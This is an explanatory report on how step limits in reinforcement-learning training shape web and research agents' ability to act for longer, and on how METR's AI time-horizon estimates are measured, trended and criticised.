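Developers who train agents with reinforcement learning usually limit the number of actions in each attempt, much as they set a token budget for a reasoning model. Some academic studies state this limit, so researchers can raise it after training and test whether the agent uses the extra actions. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish it, and the best-known evidence on how those models handle long tasks is the time horizon, which is based on how long the same tasks take people.

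### Web agents trained with short and long limits

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents based on Gemma 3 12B to use websites. At each step, an agent could click, type, scroll, go back, search the web, or stop and answer. It had a list of all its past actions but saw only the three most recent pages. The tests came from WebArena, a collection of simulated sites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. Most of its tasks take about six steps, and the agents could take up to 30.

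Before any training, Shen and colleagues improved the agent's results by making it act for longer. Prompting it to think again whenever it declared a task finished raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. In one case, the agent had stopped after finding the right address on a page, but when prompted, it noticed that the task was to change the address. Spending a similar amount of computation on longer reasoning before each action, or on a vote among several possible actions, added less than three percentage points. An extra action can bring up a page with new information, which extra reasoning can't do. Prompting the agent too many times did some harm because it began to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

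The researchers then trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. They used several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each with new runs.

The agent trained with a limit of five steps learned quickly, but its success rate fell as training continued. In tests, it often stopped too early, although it was allowed 30 steps. Every run it had learned from ended within five steps, and tasks that needed more exploration contributed few or no successful runs.

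The agent with a limit of 20 steps initially learned to go back or click on random links, because rejection fine-tuning reinforces every step of a successful run, useful or not. It took several rounds of training to recover. Longer limits helped most on complicated sites and made little difference on the forum.

Short training examples do not always make a model stop early. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments, the model could still use a large budget after rejection fine-tuning on reasoning that ended naturally within a small one. Shen's agents, however, trained repeatedly on their own latest runs, so a slight tendency to stop early could have grown with each round.

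#### Raising the limit during training

Shen and colleagues solved much of the problem by starting with a low limit and raising it. They tried two schedules. In round i of training, the limit was either

min(10 + i, 30) or min(10 · i, 30).

The second schedule reaches 30 steps by the third round, while the first reaches only about 20 after ten. At that point, the success rate was 32.25% with the second schedule and 29.5% with the first. The researchers suggest that early practice with longer runs keeps the agent from settling on shortcuts. The second schedule also gave the agent much more practice at the step limit used in the tests.

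They repeated the comparison with far more training tasks and two full benchmarks. WebVoyager uses real websites.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit from the start was worse than no training. When the limit rose during training, the agent's runs first became shorter and then longer, and it went back and searched more often once the limit reached 30. One task was to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent kept returning to the first recipe it found. Later, it gave up on two unsuitable recipes and found one that qualified.

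The model was already capable of these behaviors before training, so the improvement seems to come mostly from selecting among existing behaviors. The agent also used them where they did not help. It solved 48% of the Amazon tasks, compared with 74% for the agent trained with a limit of 10, and it did worse on GitHub too. It sometimes left such sites to search the web when their own filters would have worked better.

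The agent with the rising limit was trained with up to 30 steps, so its success on WebArena's 30-step tests is not extrapolation. The agents with lower limits do test extrapolation, and the five-step agent failed to extrapolate.

### Rebuilding the workspace every round

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) took an agent much further past its trained limit. The agent, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, searches the web to answer difficult questions. It was trained with at most 32 rounds per question and then allowed up to 2,048.

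In each round, the model reads the question, a report on what it has found so far, and its last action with the result. It reasons about these, rewrites the report and chooses another action. A program carries out the action and prepares the input for the next round:

next input = (question, new report, latest action, latest result).

In IterResearch, the program discards the earlier reasoning and web pages, so the input stays about the same size however many rounds have passed. In the more common design, ReAct, the program adds every action and result to one growing history. A history of 2,048 rounds would fit in IterResearch's 40,000-token context only if the rounds averaged fewer than 20 tokens each.

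The success rate rose from 3.5% to 42.5% as the limit rose from 2 rounds to 2,048. These two scores do not show how much of the gain came from raising the limit past 32. An agent that has to answer after two rounds can barely search, so part of the gain probably came within the trained range.

The agent may also have used far fewer rounds than the limit, because it can answer at any point and training favored short runs. In training, if a run succeeds in round T, the action in round t gets a reward of γᵀ⁻ᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, the first action gets a reward of 0.96 if the agent succeeds in five rounds and 0.83 if it takes 20.

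Rebuilding the input helps because the input at round 500 looks much like the input at round 20. An agent with a growing history would face a much longer text at round 500 than any in its training. Chen and colleagues also treat each round as a separate training example, so a run of 20 rounds gives the model 20 examples of turning a report and a new result into a better report and a sensible next action. Rebuilding the input should also reduce self-conditioning, because an early mistake stays in the input only if the model puts it in the report. But a mistake that gets into the report can persist, and the model may leave out something it needs later.

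### How much the surrounding program contributes

A harness is the program that runs an agent's tools and decides what text the model sees. To test how much their harness helps without training, Chen and colleagues used it with leading commercial models. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, these models scored 12.7 to 19.2 points higher than they did with ReAct. The harness therefore accounted for a large part of the improvement, at least for those models.

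In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used GRPO to train the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, both on its own and in several harnesses. They then compared how these setups performed on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the longest test, the model had to find passages in texts of up to 4 million tokens after training on texts of at most 64,000 tokens.

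The most successful harness, called a Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps the long text outside the model's context. The model writes short programs that divide the text into pieces, call a language model on each piece and combine the answers. If the task is to label every line of a long document and each call handles 50 lines, a document eight times as long needs eight times as many calls, but the calls stay the same length. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as "locally in-distribution", because each call is familiar even though the whole task is new.

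The model without a harness often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the RLM, performance on the long tasks rose closely with performance in training. A simpler harness that let the model write code also generalized well on tasks that a program could solve entirely, such as following links in a graph, but it did worse when many pieces of the text needed a language model's judgment.

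A harness does not guarantee that a model can handle longer tasks, because the model has to learn a method that works at any length. A third harness, Pi, could also store the text in a file and call other agents, but the model using it learned to read a fixed portion of the data or write out long lists by hand. These methods worked on short tasks and failed on long ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of training the model while keeping the harness the same. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on simpler, artificial versions of the situations it would meet in the RLM, some with made-up results from the other calls. Its performance on eight difficult long-text tasks rose by 26.9% on average, and it used about half as many tokens.

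Training and ordinary code both contribute to this result. Training taught the model to write a program that works at more than one length, which counts as a procedure under the definition used here. Ordinary code then repeats the steps without becoming less reliable as their number grows. It is harder to say whether training constructed the procedure, because the model could already write code and may have occasionally produced similar programs.

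These tests also vary the length of the input more than the number of decisions the model makes. The same few lines of code can loop over 10 pieces of text or 640, whereas in 640 rounds of web search, each result can change what the agent should do next.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

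METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

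P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)ᵝ],

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t = H, the formula gives 50%. If H is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and about 9% of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes.

The logistic curve allows for much more success on long tasks than the pⁿ formula for a chain of equally reliable steps, because some long tasks may be easy for the model for reasons unrelated to their length. Under the formula, if a two-hour chain succeeds half the time, a chain ten times as long succeeds 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%.

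A measured time horizon also depends on the harness. METR tests harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a suitable one for each model, so the time horizon describes the model and harness together.

### From two hours to a work week

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 update, reports that the newer estimates showed much faster growth. METR (2026) changed the set of tasks in that update and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the uncertainty of the old ones.

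By then the best models were becoming too capable for METR's task set to measure well. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

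On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

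| Model | Estimated 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Faisal |

The estimates come from different versions of the test, so the exact ratios between them mean little.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's released data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,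 so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. The analysis could not rule out a different bias, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

However, multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

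### Why longer horizons are weak evidence of extrapolation

Rising time horizons show that newer models can complete harder and longer tasks. They are much weaker evidence that a model can act for more steps than it did in training, because time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not how many steps the model takes. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A person might spend an afternoon reading about an unfamiliar software library and testing snippets of code, while a model that already knows the library might write the whole program at once. A model with more knowledge could therefore have a longer time horizon without taking more steps.

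METR also excludes some of the simplest tests of length. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could divide them up. It wants tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried. On this view, the multiplication lists and running sums in earlier sections would count as long tasks only in part, or not at all.

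Success also depends heavily on differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on only one task in 64. The tasks that GPT-5 always failed must have been harder for it in ways that human completion time does not measure. They may have needed a skill or knowledge that it lacked.

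An ability to keep going probably accounts for part of the growth in measured time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This may mean that fine-tuning strengthened the ability to keep going, but the paper compares whole models that differ in size, pre-training and post-training, so we can't tell from it what fine-tuning did to any one of them.

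The largest gap in the evidence is that outside researchers do not know how long the tasks used to train leading models were. If a developer trains a model on tasks that take people a week, and the model then completes other week-long tasks, it has generalized to new tasks but not to a greater length. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers commonly train models on complete runs of a coding agent on difficult programming benchmarks. Without knowing how long those runs were, outside researchers cannot tell whether a leading model has exceeded them.

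More reinforcement learning could also explain why horizons began to grow faster. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026. If developers used some of the computation for reinforcement learning on longer tasks, the number of steps agents were trained on may have risen along with their horizons.

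### Tests that resemble the training

METR's software tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and such tasks are convenient for reinforcement learning. A model may therefore have a long time horizon on these tasks partly because its developers trained it on similar ones.

METR's November update tested this concern by including work that depends more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Success on a week of checkable software work evidently does not guarantee success at judging an argument, even though judging an argument may take much less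 time. But the result does not isolate the effect of training, because judgment may be harder to learn as well as harder to reward.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam compares them with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because these benchmark-based horizons are extrapolations from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, not METR measurements.

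Naam also gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. By these figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about 9 minutes.

Some of this gap may come from the tasks people give agents at work, which can be unclear or impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any length. The 80% horizon is therefore especially sensitive to such tasks, and a low 80% horizon does not show that the agent breaks down after a certain number of steps.

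METR had already acknowledged much of this criticism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and says that agents do worse on messier ones. They also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. But METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. Resemblance to training tasks may help explain why horizons are so much longer in some fields than in others, but growth across several fields makes it less likely that practice on software tasks like METR's explains the whole trend.
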